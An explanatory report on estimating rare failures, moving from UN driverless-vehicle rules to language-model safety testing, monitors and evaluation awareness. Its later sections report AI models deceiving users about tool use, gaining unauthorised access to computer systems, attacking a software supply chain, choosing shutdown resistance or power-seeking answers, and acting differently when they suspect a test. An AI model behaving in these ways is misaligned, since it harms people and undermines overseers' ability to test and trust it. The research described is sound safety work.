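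On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for vehicles with automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating these vehicles. They consist of two legal instruments, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation.

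Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. A new UN Regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so January is more likely for that regulation.

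GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online database of vehicle regulations, summarises the Global Technical Regulation as proposed. Manufacturers must test virtually, on a track and on real roads, present a safety case (a documented argument that the system can drive safely), and monitor the vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

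The co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Much therefore depends on how assessors judge a manufacturer's evidence that its simulator is realistic. The group has been preparing guidance on this, including ways to assess a simulator's credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. It planned to submit a revised draft in September 2026.

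Regulators are also considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules, using the text on automated driving as a starting point. After a May 2026 workshop, participants still had to agree on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. Manufacturers find the problem difficult too. Song and colleagues asked five practitioners at a car company to rate 12 open questions about testing automated driving. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both about testing systems that use a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

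## Does the same arithmetic apply to language models?

The arithmetic of rare failures is the same for a language model as for a collision avoidance system. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, testers need a million conversations on average to see one such failure. The arithmetic is harder to apply to a language model because there is no agreed model of what users will ask, and a harmful reply is harder to recognise than a collision. A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

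### A conversation as a run

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. The text so far is the state, and each draw produces the next state. A test conversation is a run, and it fails if the model does something the testers have defined as unacceptable, such as giving instructions for making a poison.

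Many models now work as agents that run programs, edit files and search the web. Testing an agent requires simulated users, tools and files, often generated by another language model. The responses from this simulated environment act as disturbances, like the gusts and sensor errors in a flight simulator. In the aircraft study, only the environment was random, but a language model's own replies vary too.

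For a conversation with one request and one reply, the failure probability combines both kinds of chance:

p = Σ D(x) × r(x), over every possible request x.

Here D(x) is the share of all requests that are x, and r(x) is the chance that the reply to x is a failure. A p of one in 100 million could mean that one request in 100 million always produces a failure, or that every request produces a failure once in 100 million attempts. Testers would look for the first kind by varying the requests and for the second by drawing many replies to the same request. The software can also be set to always pick the most probable token, in which case r(x) is either zero or one and only the choice of request is random.

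### From a test to a billion users

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per conversation would appear about 12 times a week. A test of 100,000 conversations would have about a one in 1,000 chance of showing it once or more.

If those 100,000 conversations contained no failure, the 3/N rule would give an upper limit on p of about three in 100,000, which still allows 36,000 failures a week. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million test conversations without a failure.

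OpenAI's own tests are far smaller than that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. They aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about three in 100,000. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%.

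### Rare outputs in small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of the problem small enough to check. They estimated how often a model would produce a particular token immediately after a random input. The models had one, two or four layers, were far smaller than any commercial model, and always produced the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight precisely defined distributions. In one distribution, each string began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued with random capital letters and punctuation.

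Wu and Hilton first ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to estimate the true probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls. With that budget, unguided sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a target token whose probability is 10⁻⁷. The estimates of the true probabilities are themselves rough at the lower end, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would have come up only about four times.

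Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score, treating each position in the string separately. The other took a random walk through complete strings, changing one token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens that mattered. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

Another method estimated the target's probability without searching for an input that produced it. It recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the output step, split each set into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives up to 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. It was less accurate than importance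 sampling but more accurate than the equivalent of unguided sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because searching for a failing input can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because all the codes are about equally likely.

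Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem in how Wu and Hilton scored these methods. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no input that produced the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester would not have those probabilities in practice, since the test is meant to estimate them.

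Parulekar and Liu's replacement gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also applied splitting to the activations, with each level bringing the target token closer to being chosen. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on how the tester weighs missing a danger against raising a false alarm.

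### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied commercial models from Anthropic and behaviours closer to real misuse. A request can be dangerous even if the model refuses it in a test, so they measured the probability that the model would comply, which they call the request's elicitation probability, r(x). If the model would comply once in 10,000 attempts, r(x) is 0.0001. A test that draws only one reply to such a request would nearly always record a safe result and miss this risk.

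Their forecast follows the most dangerous requests as the sample grows:

1. Measure r(x) for a sample of requests, for example 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each into a score, −ln(−ln r(x)).
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

On this line, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests typically succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A small measurement error can change the forecast a great deal. If the second probability were 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 10% to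 about 1%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

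They also forecast how often different instructions from an app developer, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. These answers included resisting shutdown or seeking power. When no sampled instruction had produced the misaligned answer, the forecast frequency was typically off by a factor of 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

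These errors are large by the standards of aircraft testing, but an unguided test with no failures gives only an upper limit. A greater concern is how far the forecast extends. Jones and colleagues checked their method on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but one request from each of 1.2 billion users is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 requests. They expect the line to extend that far but could not check it. They also drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests after seeing what works.

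### What token probabilities offer

Most of the forecasts for dangerous substances needed no repeated sampling, because the model outputs the probability of every token in a reply, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of the reply. This takes a single pass through the text, even for a reply with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which no tester would ever see the model write.

A driving simulator can also calculate the likelihood of a disturbance, but only from the engineers' assumptions about other drivers. A language model's token probabilities are part of the system being tested. With the same text and settings, the same probabilities apply in actual use, so this half of the calculation has no error from modelling assumptions.

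However, the same dangerous instructions can appear in countless wordings, so to find the probability of the behaviour, a tester would have to add up the exact probabilities of all of them. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller test in which they drew 100 to 500 replies to each request and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically within a factor of 1.5, but drawing the replies took far more computation. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are also harder to test, because the probability of an answer depends on all the reasoning that could have come before it.

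Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used token probabilities for importance sampling. They averaged a model's activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then added the difference between the averages to the activations while the model generated replies. The altered model gave harmful replies more often. They weighted each harmful reply using its probabilities under the original and altered models.

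A long reply has hundreds of tokens, so the weights could vary as widely as they did with the irrelevant drivers in the car-following example. Angell and colleagues dealt with this partly by having the altered model write only the first tokens and the original model write the rest. For the later tokens, both probabilities are the same and cancel out. They report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than unguided sampling, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Their reference values came from 10,000 unguided replies per request. At that probability, those replies would contain only about one failure, so the comparison is weakest for the rarest failures.

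They also showed how much a test can miss if it uses only one reply. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, first generating one reply from the most probable tokens and then sampling 10,000 replies at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
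| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied on single replies differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 replies. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. A precise value of r(x) for one wording is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will respond to other people, who may word the same question differently.

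### Which requests will users send?

Token probabilities give r(x) but not D(x), the share of each request in real use. To estimate the equivalent distribution, researchers testing aircraft systems could start from radar records of the national airspace. There is no comparable shared record of requests to language models, and those requests change with the news, the school year and what the latest model can do.

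One solution is to define an artificial distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) drew a short list of random numbers and used a formula to turn it into a string of tokens. They applied subset simulation to these numbers, with each level requiring a more extreme reply. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so they could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. They looked for extremely long replies and, in the open models, endless repetition, and could estimate the probability of such replies with as few as 200 prompts.

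The estimates varied substantially with the formula that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe them as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

A developer with millions of users can instead sample from past conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

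For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate mainly where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

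The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these releases, the simulator therefore caused more error than the change in users' requests.

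Their sample still excluded business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Researchers outside OpenAI have even less data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The result is useful to outsiders, but it concerns fairly common behaviours in ordinary chat. For a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸, a handful of unusual users could determine the rate, and one person who found a working request could share it with thousands of others.

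### False alarms and missed failures

A flight simulator detects a near mid-air collision by comparing two distances with fixed limits. Some language model failures are as easy to check, including the overlong replies that Eshra and colleagues counted. But deciding whether a reply is deceptive or dangerous takes judgement, and a million conversations are too many for people to read, so testers usually use another language model to do it.

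Suppose this judge wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000, and the true failure probability is one in a million. A million runs then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 32 by chance, so the tester can't tell from the total whether it includes a real failure. More runs would help only if the tester knew the judge's error rate to within a tenth of a percent of its value.

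The judge's false alarms also affect the results for repeated requests. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply after 10,000 attempts, even if the model never produced a harmful one. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for that model's replies.

A second check can remove most false alarms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. If the second review had wrongly flagged one in 1,000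 of its transcripts, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that isn't a failure probability for Claude, because the transcripts came from many kinds of tests and training. All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests that were built by one outside partner and connected to the internet by a configuration mistake.

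Judges also miss failures. An earlier Anthropic search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of tests with internet access, which included the fourth incident. If a judge catches only half of failures, a test with no flagged runs supports a limit of 6/N instead of 3/N. The share a judge catches is hard to measure when a failure is so rare that the testers have no examples of it.

Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after a release, which makes the two rates comparable but not necessarily accurate. A judge that always misses some form of deception will give a low rate both times, so the prediction will appear to be confirmed. Williams and colleagues also note that judges often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less openly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release,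 reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### When the model suspects a test

The ACAS X software computes its instructions the same way in a simulator and in an aircraft. A language model's reply, however, may depend on clues in its input that it is being tested, such as an exam-style question or an implausible company name. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

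Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 conversations when it treats them as real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, it will fail four times per million conversations in testing and 95 times per million in use. Testing would then underestimate the failure rate in use by a factor of about 24, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

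The 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 acts this way, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and behave no differently. Anthropic's stricter measure counts transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggests that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that this figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

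The direction is uncertain because a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people through their software supply chain during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

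Testers can make clues that a conversation is a test rarer by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate was similar for real conversations that the team had continued with a simulated reply.

Agents are harder to test in this way because their tools and files have to look real too. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools for programming tasks done by OpenAI staff. A second model tried to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, a database of earlier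 tool responses and read-only network access. A more capable model might still notice differences that this one missed.

Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Testers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution. That chance could be far too small for sampling to detect. Wu and Hilton's own methods have so far estimated only the probability of a single token, in models with at most four layers.
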